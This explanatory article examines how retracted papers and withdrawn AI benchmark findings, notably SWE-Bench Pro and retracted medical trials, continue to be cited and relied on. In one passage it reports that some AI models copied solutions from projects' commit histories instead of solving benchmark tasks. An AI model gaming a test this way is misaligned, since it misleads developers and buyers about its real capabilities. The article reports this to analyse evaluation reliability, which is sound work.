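# How withdrawn AI evaluations and incident findings stay in use

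## What it means to withdraw a finding, and what it means to rely on one

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised AI developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, a test of how well AI models write software. OpenAI retracted that advice in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken.

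A withdrawn finding is any result, test, dataset, claim or report that its issuer, or a body with authority over it, has told people not to rely on in its published form. Academic publishing has the longest experience with withdrawn findings. Journals retracted more than 10,000 articles in 2023, and the Retraction Watch database, which tracks retractions, held more than 63,000 by February 2026, according to the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH, 2026). Many of those articles still collect citations. AI developers, regulators and buyers depend on other kinds of findings, which their issuers sometimes have to correct or withdraw too.

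Much of the AI material comes in four forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model, and it often includes benchmark scores as evidence. An incident database collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems, from the press, companies or official investigators. A training corpus is the text a language model learns from, and an error in it can reappear in the model's answers without a source.

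### Notices in science and in AI

A retraction is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journal editors. Its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) reserve retraction for work so flawed that its "findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon", whether through honest error or misconduct. Under these guidelines, the journal's editor makes the final decision unless the editor has a conflict of interest, and the publisher can investigate and advise. Cambridge University Press issues retractions itself only in rare cases, such as when a journal has closed and no editor remains.

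A retracted paper normally stays online. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern* (2024), by NISO, the US standards body for libraries and publishers, treats the retraction notice as a separate publication. It reserves the word "removal" for rare cases, such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy, in which the publisher takes down the full text and leaves only the bibliographic record.

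A journal issues a correction to change part of a paper without withdrawing the rest. *Corrections and Version Control*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), calls for a notice detailing the changes, a new dated version, an archive of the old versions and a flag on each of them. A correction can be enough even when a coding mistake has altered figures throughout an article, provided the conclusions hold. If the conclusions change but the mistake was honest and the underlying science looks valid, the journal can retract the paper and republish a corrected version.

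In November 2026, the US National Academies postponed a report on corrections and retractions by five days and checked every citation, because some references gave authors' first names wrongly (*Statement on Publication of New Report*, 2026). It did not have to change any of the report's conclusions.

An expression of concern is a warning that an editor publishes while the facts are unsettled. COPE's 2025 guidance recommends one when a credible concern will take several months to resolve, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The editor may later clear the paper, correct it or retract it. If nobody can resolve the matter, the warning can stay up permanently.

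The delayed report, which the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* page summarizes, sets a target of 25 weeks between an editor learning of a concern and the notice being published, with longer allowed for complex cases. OpenAI's endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro lasted less time than that, about 19 weeks from February 23 to July 8. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* gives July 8 as the date of the retraction.

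Datasets and benchmarks usually have no editor. In a dataset takedown, the creator or host stops offering the files. The nearest equivalent in publishing is a removal, but the host of a dataset may leave no record of the takedown and give no reason for it. Anyone who has already downloaded the files still has them, and derived datasets, which other people built from the original, stay available until their own hosts take them down.

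Benchmark versioning is closer to a correction, because the maintainer repairs or deletes faulty tasks and gives the result a new version number. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller procedure. A benchmark can be partially deprecated, which means the issuer updates it and keeps the valid parts, or fully deprecated, which means people stop using it to evaluate current and future models. In both cases the issuer would publish the reasons, name any replacement, explain how to interpret past scores, and send the notice through the same channels used to release the benchmark. The benchmark's creators are best placed to issue the notice because they know the test best. If they have abandoned it, a government agency, industry consortium or public-interest group could act instead, with an appeals process for anyone who objects. The procedure is a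 workshop proposal, and the paper notes that no regulation requires anyone to reassess whether a benchmark is still valid.

### Test, score, claim, recommendation

When people say that an AI evaluation "has been withdrawn", they could mean the test, a score on it, a claim based on the score, or a recommendation to use the test. Any of these can be withdrawn without the others, and different people are often responsible for them.

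Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro, so withdrawing or repairing the test was up to Scale AI. The scores belong to whoever ran the models and published the results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had dropped the test from its rankings before OpenAI reported its finding, but for a different reason. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past code changes, instead of solving the tasks.

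Claims are tied even more loosely to the recorded results. OpenAI reported that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The claim that coding ability therefore more than tripled can be false even if both percentages accurately record the scoring program's output. It could also be roughly right for other reasons.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, but it advised developers only to examine results on the test carefully. A lab that carefully checked its score and reported it a week later would still have been following that advice. Reporting the score would be harder to defend if the maker of SWE-Bench Pro had disowned the test.

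It also matters whether a finding was wrong or is only outdated. An outdated finding was right when published but no longer describes current systems. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) makes this distinction for journals. It says corrections are for errors of fact that the authors should have recognized at the time, and that "evolving science and methods are not errors". A 2023 model's score on a sound test is still correct for that model, so a reader can properly cite it with its date.

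San Joaquin and colleagues use "deprecation" for both outdated and faulty benchmarks, which blurs the distinction. One of their grounds for deprecation is saturation, where models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Old scores remain valid in that case. Another ground is a high rate of errors in the answer key. They cite a check of MMLU, a widely used question set for language models, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analyzed, so scores on those questions were unreliable from the start. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, is harder to classify. The test may have been sound and the early scores right, while the scores of later models that learned the answers are inflated. Whether such a benchmark is outdated or faulty depends on which model's score is being used.

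### From a faulty task to a purchase

Relying on a finding means using it as a reason for a conclusion or decision, which many citations don't do. An author can list a retracted paper among earlier work, or cite it as an example of fraud, without relying on it. But when an author uses a paper as evidence, retracting the paper removes some of the support for the argument.

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI case in which a 2020 OpenAI paper gave a formula for how far a model's output shifts when it generates several answers and keeps the best-rated one. Other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a model optimizes too hard for a rating. Later work showed that the formula gives only a loose upper bound on the shift. As of June 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether this changes the earlier results.

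Data can be reused without being cited. If a team trains a model on a dataset or merges it into a larger one, the result depends on the original data even if no paper cites it. Decisions are even harder to trace, because a company that buys a product or releases a model rarely publishes the sources it relied on. This makes the subject difficult to study, since most people care about the decisions but citations are easier to count.

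SWE-bench Verified, the older test that OpenAI wanted developers to replace with SWE-Bench Pro, has 500 tasks, each taken from a resolved issue in an open-source project. The model is given the issue text and the code from before the fix, and it passes only if its change passes all the hidden tests. In one faulty task, pylint-4551, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program expects. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name. OpenAI explained that a model can solve the problem and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

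That failure lowers the model's score by 0.2 percentage points. The developer then publishes the total score in a system card as part of the evidence for what the model can do. OpenAI says evaluation results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

The remaining steps in this chain are invented, but they have real counterparts. An analyst writing a policy report takes the percentage from the card or a public dashboard and describes the model as strong or weak at coding. (The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs such a dashboard. It wrote in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it moved the dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro partly to "ground AI safety discussions".) A procurement officer reads the report and buys accordingly.

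Suppose the benchmark's maintainers post a notice that pylint-4551 is faulty. Most people who see it follow the benchmark. For the notice to affect the purchase, somebody has to re-score the model, the developer has to amend the card for a model it may have replaced by then, the analyst has to notice and revise the report, and the officer has to reopen a file that closed months ago. If each of these four steps happened half the time, independently of the others, the notice would affect one purchase in sixteen. The half is made up and probably too high. The card also gives a percentage without naming the task, and the report may replace the percentage with an adjective, so the officer could read the notice and not realize it concerned the purchase.

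Relying on a withdrawn finding often does no harm. A difference of 0.2 points is no reason to change suppliers, and a fault that hurts every model equally leaves their ranking unchanged. There is far more reason to look again when about 30% of the tasks are in doubt. The direction of the error also matters. Overly strict tests, like the one for pylint, fail correct work and make a model look weaker than it is, which is the worse mistake in a safety document. Tests that check too little pass incomplete work and make a model look stronger than it is, which misleads buyers. OpenAI found both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, along with prompts that left out requirements or pointed models toward the wrong behavior.

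### Identifiers, databases and editors

A notice about a journal article is more likely to reach readers because the article normally has a permanent identifier, usually a DOI, which keeps leading to it even if the publisher moves the page. NISO wants publishers to attach the retraction to the article's record in a form that software can read, so that library catalogs and search tools can display it. In 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues were still recommending DOIs and visible version numbers for benchmarks. Without a version number, a reader can't tell whether a score predates a repair to the benchmark. In that case, the researchers' fallback is to assume that any test run before the date of the change used the old version.

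Articles also have a central list of retractions. Crossref, which registers DOIs, secured it by agreeing to fund the Retraction Watch database. At the time, Crossref's own records held about 14,000 retractions, out of roughly 50,000 in the two collections together. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest similar lists for benchmarks and name the EU's AI Office as one body that could maintain them.

The editor probably matters most. A journal editor can retract a paper without its authors' agreement, and under COPE's guidance should not delay because they are uncooperative. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, no way to attach an erratum, and no power to make authors withdraw. Their example is Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, whose paper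 has nearly 14,000 citations. The paper's second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Schaeffer and colleagues are arguing for a new conference track and acknowledge relying partly on anecdote, but the lack of these powers is a fact about how conferences are run.

A company that publishes a system card is both author and publisher, and it often runs the tests as well. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI labs have little incentive to retire a benchmark that makes their models look superior. OpenAI's retraction is a weak counterexample, because frontier models already passed 80.3% of the public tasks, which left limited room for a new model to stand out.

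Scientific publishers also vary widely in how often they retract papers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analyzed 46,087 retractions and found that rates ranged from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi, about eighty times as high. The difference presumably reflects both how many bad papers each publisher accepted and how hard it looked for them afterwards. The rates alone can't separate these two causes, so the lack of a retraction notice on an article is weaker reassurance than it seems.

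Even a prompt and well-indexed notice might not change what later users do. A decline in use after a withdrawal is weak evidence on its own that the notice worked, because citations to most papers fall with age anyway, and labs drop old benchmarks once scores approach the ceiling. Researchers need to compare what users did after the notice with what the same users would have done without one, which can only be estimated.

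## Citations to papers after retraction

In 1998, John Budd and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on 235 retracted biomedical articles, which had received 2,034 citations after retraction. The researchers examined 299 of those citations, all from core clinical journals. Only 19 acknowledged the retraction.

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, did a similar count on a much larger scale. They started with the 7,813 papers that PubMed, an index of biomedical research, listed as retracted in August 2020. In a search of two million open-access articles, they found 13,252 sentences or table cells that cited one of these papers and were published after the calendar year of its retraction. Of these, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

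Their software looked for words such as "retract" and "withdrawn" near the citation, or for a reference to the retraction notice, and they checked each hit by hand. This search could miss an author who only called the paper fraudulent, but the undercount is probably small. For *Propagation of Error*, Cor and Sood (2022) had people read 256 articles from many fields that cited a retracted paper a year or more after its retraction. Only 22 (8.6%) mentioned a problem.

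So most authors who cite a retracted paper don't mention the retraction. These counts don't include authors who saw the notice and left the paper out.

### Why the share of later citations misleads

Many studies report the share of a paper's citations that arrive after its retraction. Cor and Sood put it at at least 31% for about 3,000 retracted articles. *Citations After Retraction* (Hartley Belmar, 2025), a one-page summary of preliminary findings, gives 56%. Neither number measures whether retraction works, because citations to a paper rise and then fall as it ages, whether or not it is retracted.

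Suppose a paper collects 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10 citations in its first five years, and the journal retracts it at the end of year three. If everybody ignores the retraction, 30 of the 90 citations come afterwards. If the retraction prevents 60% of the later citations, 12 of 72 do. The share falls from 33% to 17%, and a reader who saw only the second figure would have no way of knowing that it represented a success. The date of the retraction changes the share even more:

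| When the journal retracts | Effect on later citations | Before | After | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year three | None | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| End of year three | 60% fewer | 60 | 12 | 17% |
| End of year one | None | 10 | 80 | 89% |
| End of year one | 60% fewer | 10 | 32 | 76% |

A prompt retraction that prevents 48 citations therefore looks much worse, at 76%, than a late one that prevents none.

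Comparing yearly averages before and after the retraction doesn't solve the problem. In the year-three case, where the retraction has no effect, the average drops from 20 to 15 citations a year, which looks like a 25% reduction caused by the retraction. In the year-one case, the average would rise from 10 to 12 even if the retraction prevented 40% of later citations. The systematic review *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that 238 retracted articles, about 30%, had more citations after retraction than before, but some of those retractions may still have been quite effective.

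The choice of cutoff also affects the share of citations counted as post-retraction. The retracted articles in Cor and Sood's sample had 39,792 citations before retraction and about 34,000 after it, so the share is 46% if every later citation counts. It drops to 31% when they leave out the first year after retraction to allow for publication delays. Hsiao and Schneider cite a median of 224 days between submission and publication at medical journals, so many authors finished their manuscripts before the retraction notice existed. Hartley Belmar's higher share also coincides with faster detection, a median of one year, compared with two years from publication to retraction in Cor and Sood's sample.

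### Comparisons with unretracted papers

Researchers need to compare retracted papers with unretracted ones of the same age to separate the effect of retraction from the effect of age. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, matched retracted papers with unretracted papers from the same journal and year, with more than 3,000 in each group. They counted citations for up to five years before and after the retraction. The retracted papers fell from 4.85 citations a year to 1.93, while the controls rose from 3.88 to 4.73 over the same years.

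The standard way to combine these four numbers is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the controls from the change in the retracted papers. The retracted papers lost 2.92 citations a year while the controls gained 0.85, so the estimated effect is a loss of about 3.8 a year. It can also be a proportion. The controls grew by 22%, and at that rate the retracted papers would have reached 5.9 citations a year. Their actual 1.93 is 67% lower. (Kühberger and colleagues give a figure of about 60%, which is the drop from 4.85 to 1.93 without the growth in the controls.)

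The method compares changes in citations because retracted papers and their controls start at different levels. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that retracted papers had more citations than others before retraction. If a retracted paper falls from 10 citations a year to 4, and its control gets 4 throughout, their citations after retraction are identical even though the retracted paper has lost 60%. The different starting levels probably explain an early disagreement between two studies. Neale and colleagues (2010) compared only citations after retraction and found no significant difference between retracted and control papers. *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) compared changes and found an "immediate, severe, and long-lived decline". Furman himself explained the disagreement this way in a 2012 comment on The Scholarly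 Kitchen, a publishing blog.

The blog's article also reports that, across 677 retractions, yearly citations fell by 65% relative to papers published just before and after the retracted ones. The decline was 50% in the first year and reached 72% by the tenth.

*Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with 1,037 retractions and found a 69% fall in citations. The fall was 73% for papers with discredited findings, 66% for those with doubtful findings, and 38% for those whose findings still stood. The order makes sense, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant.

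Cor and Sood found a smaller fall, of about half, using 5,755 control articles. Their model is

log(expected citations per year) = a + b₁ × after + b₂ × retracted + b₃ × (after × retracted) + a term for each paper,

where "after" and "retracted" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The coefficient b₃ is the difference-in-differences estimate. It came out at −0.7, which means that retraction multiplied citations by e^−0.7, or about 0.5. Their sample covers all fields and seems to include more retractions that leave the findings intact. Of 100 notices they read, 39 gave plagiarism as a major reason, a category in which they included authors republishing their own work. That could account for part of the gap with the 69% estimate.

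All these estimates assume that, without the retractions, both groups would have changed at the same rate. Nobody can check this directly, and it may not hold. Kühberger and colleagues suggest that papers attract scrutiny because they are well known. If journals tend to retract papers when they are best known, some of the fall in citations would have happened anyway.

The early retractions in their data help address this concern. Papers retracted within two years of publication started at about 0.6 citations a year, the same as their controls, so they had no lead to lose. They rose to 1.53 while the controls rose to 5.09, a relative loss of about 72%. Without the controls, retraction would seem to have more than doubled their citations.

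Furman, Azoulay and Kühberger and their colleagues all took biomedical retractions from PubMed or its core database, over overlapping periods, so they must have counted many of the same papers. This makes the agreement between the studies a little weaker as evidence than it would be if the samples were separate, but a fall of 50% to 70% is still a reasonable estimate of the average effect.

### Losses among related papers

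Azoulay and colleagues also asked what happens to unretracted papers on the same topic. They found these papers with PubMed's "related articles" tool, which compares subject keywords assigned by professional indexers. They kept only papers published before the retraction and dropped any that shared an author with the retracted paper. The controls were neighboring papers in the same journal issues.

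Papers related to a retracted paper lost 5.7% of their citations relative to the controls. Citations to the two groups followed similar trends until the retraction, after which the gap widened and showed no sign of closing. The loss per paper is small, but a paper whose retraction discredited its findings had about 60 related papers on average, and Azoulay and colleagues estimate the total loss at 75 citations per field. Fewer new papers appeared in these fields afterwards, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more sharply.

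Some of these changes in citations are a sensible response to bad science. Citations fell 14.8% for related papers that had cited the retracted one, some of which had presumably built on it. Citations rose about 6% for earlier papers that the retracted one had cited, perhaps because researchers went back to work they could still trust. When the retraction left the findings intact, citations to related papers did not fall.

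Other results look more like guilt by association. Among retractions that invalidated the findings, related papers lost 7.8% of their citations when the cause was deliberate deception, but none on average when it was an honest mistake, even though a result from a contaminated sample is as useless as a fabricated one. Academics also reacted much more strongly than scientists in industry, who presumably worry less about how citing a tainted field will look to their colleagues.

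Azoulay and colleagues warn that an author may leave out a citation for strategic reasons while still using the idea, and is more likely to get away with it when the uncited paper is close to a retracted one. In any study of this kind, a fall in citations can therefore overstate the fall in reliance.

### The Asemi trials

In a 2026 preprint, Hugo Studd and three colleagues found "little evidence" that any type of editorial notice, including retraction, had a meaningful effect on citations. They followed citations to 172 reports of clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher in Iran, whose work they had reported to journals in 2019. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*, journals had retracted 23 of the papers, issued expressions of concern about 38, put some other notice on 41 and left 70 unmarked. (That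 makes 102 marked papers, although a chart caption in the same article says 151.) Citations to both marked and unmarked papers peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, then declined in much the same way.

They were not surprised, because the notices had come an average of five years after publication, when citations were around their peak and the trials were probably embedded in databases and other papers. But timing alone is a poor explanation. Although a late notice has fewer citations left to prevent, it should still prevent a similar proportion of them if readers heed it, as late retractions did in Kühberger and colleagues' data. Citations to papers retracted more than two years after publication fell from 5.46 a year to 2.15, a relative fall of just over 60%, while citations to their controls went from 4.40 to 4.50. The average delay for these papers must have been longer than the 3.9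 years for the whole sample, so it was probably close to the delay for Asemi's.

The type of notice probably matters more. If retraction cut citations by 65% and the milder notices had no effect, the average fall across the 102 flagged papers would be only about 15%, which would be hard to detect. Studd and colleagues considered retractions separately, but 23 retracted papers is a small sample when citation counts vary so much. Many of the milder notices were also easy to miss. In a comment under the article, the researchers wrote that the publishers Springer Nature and Thieme had posted many of these notices on article webpages, but that the notices had not reached indexing services.

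It's less likely that clinical trials are a special case. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study of 387 retracted trials whose citations did fall after retraction, with a larger fall for papers in mass retractions that received wide media coverage. Ageing could explain some of the overall fall, but not why publicity made it larger. Hsiao and Schneider also describe a study of 304 articles that found a fall only among papers from the top quarter of journals. Asemi's trials appeared in 65 different journals, so some of their readers may never have seen a retraction notice.

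The comparison papers could also hide part of an effect. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that when a scientist has a paper retracted, citations to that person's earlier, unretracted papers drop by about 10%. Asemi's unmarked papers may have lost citations in the same way, but a 10% drop is too small to hide a 65% one.

Studd and colleagues believe their result applies generally because the trials came from 25 publishers. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the 2022 count, told Retraction Watch she was less convinced. Her caution seems right for retractions, because thousands of other papers show a large average fall in citations. The larger studies did not examine expressions of concern or editors' notes, so the Asemi trials are more informative about those, and their result is discouraging.

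### What the remaining citations do

Citations after retraction are unevenly spread across papers. Three quarters of the papers in Hsiao and Schneider's data had six citations or fewer after the year of retraction, but one had 844. Kühberger and colleagues give the example of a paper on visfatin, a protein secreted by body fat, which had 232 citations before its retraction in 2007 and 1,192 afterwards. They note that little is known about why some retractions stop citations and others don't.

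Some of these citations are harmless. Of the 722 that acknowledged a retraction, Hsiao and Schneider classified 453 as describing related work, 62 as giving an example of problematic science and 35 as explaining why the author had excluded the paper. The author used something from the retracted paper in only 20. Others are to findings that are still sound. Azoulay and colleagues judged that 202 of their 1,104 retractions cast no doubt on the results, for instance because the publisher had printed an article twice by mistake.

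The large majority of citations don't mention the retraction, and these are harder to judge. In a later study, Budd and colleagues read 247 citations to papers retracted in 2000. Fourteen acknowledged the retraction. Another 193 mentioned the paper in a literature review or other background passage, implying that it was valid but making little use of it. The remaining 40 discussed it favorably and in substance, usually in the methods, findings or discussion, and some treated it as a basis for the new work. By that count, about one citation in six clearly relied on the retracted paper. The sample is small and old, but that share is a much better guide to the damage than the 94% of citations that didn't mention the retraction.

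A 2005 cancer paper reported that human stem cells could spontaneously turn cancerous in the laboratory. The researchers later failed to replicate the result, and evidence pointed to contaminated cell cultures. The paper had more than 375 citations when it was retracted in 2010, and Cor and Sood counted over 400 more by January 2022, most of which raised no concern about the paper. One 2012 article relied on the retracted finding, citing the supposed cancer risk as an obstacle to using a treatment that the same article reported to be effective.

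Passing mentions can also do some harm, because they add to the retracted paper's citation count. Cor and Sood point out that readers take this count as a sign of credibility.

Hsiao and Schneider found that authors cited retracted papers in much the same sections of their own papers before and after retraction. The share of citations in introductions and background sections rose from 24% to 30%, and the share in methods sections fell from 7% to 5%. This is compatible with the large fall in citations, because news of a retraction may reach some researchers, who stop citing the paper, and miss others, who cite it as before. Many researchers work from saved copies. Cor and Sood cite a study that found 1,340 retracted articles in personal libraries on Mendeley, a program for storing references.

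Authors acknowledge retractions much more often when the case is famous. The best-known example is Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* retracted partly in 2004 and fully in 2010. According to the studies Hsiao and Schneider review, 38% of citations between 2005 and 2010 acknowledged the retraction, and 72% did between 2011 and 2018. For two retracted Covid-19 papers, the figure was 47.5%. This suggests many authors who don't mention a less famous retraction don't know about it, although people also cite notorious papers for different reasons.

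Counts of direct citations miss papers that rely on a retracted paper only through another paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case in which researchers started with 35 articles that had repeated a retracted paper's methods or results, and found 161 other articles citing those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it.

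## Retracted work in medical reviews, guidelines, patents, Wikipedia and policy documents

Indirect reliance on a retracted paper is easiest to trace in medicine. Researchers collect the trials on a question into a systematic review, and many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the trials' results into one estimate. Medical societies draw on these reviews when they write guidelines for doctors. Because a meta-analysis normally lists its trials and their results, other researchers can remove a retracted trial and recalculate the estimate. Unlike a citation count, this shows whether the trial changed the reviewers' answer.

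### How one trial can change a pooled result

Suppose three trials have tested whether a drug prevents strokes. Each result is a log risk ratio, the natural logarithm of the risk of a stroke with the drug divided by the risk without it. Zero means the drug made no difference, and a negative number means fewer strokes. The three results are −0.8, −0.1 and 0, each with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.2.

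The simplest way to pool them is a weighted average, in which each trial's weight is 1 divided by its standard error squared. All three weights are 25 here, so

pooled effect = (−0.8 − 0.1 + 0) / 3 = −0.30

standard error = 1 / √(25 + 25 + 25) ≈ 0.115

z = −0.30 / 0.115 ≈ −2.6

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if z is beyond ±1.96, so this one is significant. The result corresponds to a 26% lower risk of stroke.

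If a journal retracts the first trial, the pooled effect of the other two is −0.05, with a standard error of about 0.141 and a z of about −0.35. The estimated reduction in risk is now 5%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 28% reduction to a 26% increase, so the pooled result is no longer good evidence that the drug works.

The pooled result also depends on the method. Many reviewers use a random-effects model, which allows the drug's true effect to differ between trials. These three results are so far apart that a common version of the model gives a standard error of about 0.25 and a z of −1.2, even with the first trial included. A reviewer who used it would not have reported a significant benefit, so the review would have needed less correction after the retraction.

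### 3,902 recalculated meta-analyses

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this kind of recalculation on a large scale in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, published in *The BMJ* and also known as VITALITY Study I. They started with 1,330 retracted randomized trials from the Retraction Watch database. Google Scholar and Scopus listed 82,398 citations to these trials. Among the citing papers, the researchers found 847 systematic reviews that had put a retracted trial's numbers into a meta-analysis. These reviews used 312 of the trials, fewer than a quarter.

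Two groups of trained student volunteers independently copied out the data. Three specialists then calculated each meta-analysis with all its trials, to check that they could reproduce the published result to within about 0.01, and again without the retracted trials. They reproduced 3,902 of the 4,095 meta-analyses.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Meta-analyses | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|
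| Direction of the effect | 392 | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 218 | 3.9% |
| Either direction or significance | 866 | 20.6% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 659 | 15.7% |

The shares are a little lower than those calculated from the raw counts because Xu and colleagues adjusted for trials and reviews that appear in many meta-analyses. The invented stroke review would count toward the 16.0% but not the 8.4%, because its pooled effect stays slightly negative.

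About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance. That isn't surprising, because the median meta-analysis contained one retracted trial, and the median share of retracted trials was one in six. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with 10 trials as for those with 20 or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), probably because side effects are rarer and their estimates are less certain.

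Some of these changes would have happened with any trial, because removing even a sound one makes a pooled result less precise and can make it lose statistical significance. A good comparison would be to remove an unretracted trial of similar size from each meta-analysis, but Xu and colleagues don't report doing this. They do compare trials retracted for data problems with trials retracted for other reasons, and the results look almost the same. However, their figures for the second group, including the confidence intervals, are identical to those for beneficial outcomes, even though that category has more than three times as many meta-analyses. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison doesn't help much.

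Readers of any one review still need to know if its conclusion depends on a trial that nobody should rely on, whether or not a sound trial would have mattered as much.

Most of the reviewers could not have known about the retractions, because 523 of the 847 reviews came out before any of their trials was retracted. Someone would have had to redo those reviews after publication. The reviewers behind the other 324 (38%) could have checked, although some had presumably finished their work before the first retraction.

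### From the reviews to guidelines

Xu and colleagues then looked for guidelines that used the worst-affected reviews. They counted a meta-analysis as substantially affected if its direction and significance both changed, or if its direction reversed and the new result was significant. They found 218 such meta-analyses in 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents that had used those reviews. Medical and academic associations had written most of the guidelines.

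The count of 157 guidelines is too low in one respect. A meta-analysis did not qualify if it only lost statistical significance, so the stroke review would have been excluded, along with any guideline that recommended the drug because of it. In 474 meta-analyses, the significance changed but the direction stayed the same. The researchers also searched only for guidelines in English and left out those that cited a retracted trial directly.

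In another respect, 157 is too high. A review can cover dozens of outcomes, and a guideline's authors may use one that the retraction didn't affect. Xu and colleagues give the example of a 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery. One of its meta-analyses compared droperidol and granisetron in 19 trials, 16 of which were later retracted. Excluding those 16 changed the risk ratio from 1.36, which was significant, to 0.94, which was not. A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use this outcome.

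The same review had pooled eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness, and all eight were retracted. Xu and colleagues list dizziness among the substantially affected outcomes, so they apparently count the loss of every trial as a change in both direction and significance. Every trial was retracted in 205 of the original 4,095 meta-analyses, so cases like this could make up most of the 218. Having no evidence left is serious, but it's different from finding that the remaining trials show the opposite effect.

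Their example closest to an actual decision is a 2019 Canadian guideline on unexplained infertility. It advised doctors not to offer aromatase inhibitors, a class of drugs that includes letrozole, on their own, because they were no better than an older drug, clomiphene. This advice had the guideline's highest grade of evidence. In a review used for the guideline, letrozole produced 0.40 fewer ripe egg follicles than clomiphene, which was not a significant difference. Without one of the four trials, which had been retracted, letrozole produced 0.20 more, which was significant. But the outcome couples want is pregnancy, so such a small difference in follicles may not have changed the advice.

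Nobody can tell from the documents whether the panel would have given different advice without the retracted evidence, because panels also weigh other reviews, side effects, cost and their own experience. To find out, researchers would have to ask a panel to decide again without that evidence, or find records of what persuaded the panel the first time. Even if the advice would have been different, treatment might not have been, because doctors don't always follow guidelines.

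Gavi's *Retracted papers are used in clinical guidelines*, an article from the vaccine alliance, raises a different doubt. Researchers published more than 160,000 reviews between 2000 and 2019, so the affected ones are a very small share, and they may not be the good ones that influence decisions. The first point is right but not very reassuring, because many reviews have little influence on anyone. The second is harder to square with the tracing. Guideline authors had used these 68 reviews, and 19 of them came from Cochrane, an organization whose reviews professional bodies and policymakers widely use. (Cochrane now routinely checks its reviews for retracted studies, according to Retraction Watch.)

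*Beyond retractions*, a response to the study published by BMJ Group, argues that retracted trials are only a small part of the flawed evidence in medicine. This is probably true, since retractions can take years and many bad trials are never retracted. Xu and colleagues could only measure the effect of trials that journals had already retracted.

### The Sato trials

Alison Avenell, one of Studd's co-authors on the Asemi study, had earlier helped expose a Japanese research group, led by Yoshihiro Sato, that published trials of osteoporosis treatments. In *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers*, Avenell, Stewart and colleagues (2019) followed 12 of the group's trial reports on hip fractures, all in prominent journals. The journals retracted them between June 2016 and April 2019.

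By August 2016, 68 reviews, guidelines and clinical trials had cited at least one of the 12 retracted reports. The researchers examined the 32 reviews and guidelines that had used the reports, redoing the calculations where they could and otherwise relying on judgment. They concluded that without the retracted reports, the findings of 13 would probably change and those of 11 probably would not. The effect on the other 8 was unclear.

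One of the 13, a 2006 meta-analysis, found that vitamin K cut the odds of a hip fracture by 77% (odds ratio 0.23, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47). Three of its trials were Sato's. Without them, the odds ratio changed little, to 0.30, but the interval widened to between 0.05 and 1.74, so the vitamin might have prevented most fractures or caused more of them.

The reviewers had done this second calculation in 2006, because Sato's patients came from a single center and had an unusually high risk of fractures. They reported it and expressed some caution. But the published summary of Japan's 2011 osteoporosis guidelines cited the meta-analysis as its only evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures, and left out the caveat. A reader would have needed to go back to the 2006 paper to learn how much the result depended on one research group.

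In November 2018, Avenell and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had reassessed the affected publications. They found signs for only one, the vitamin K review, whose authors had published a letter and a corrected article that year. Ten of the 12 retractions were at least a year old by then, so lack of time only partly explains why they found no others. Some authors may have checked their work privately and decided it was fine, but readers had no way of knowing.

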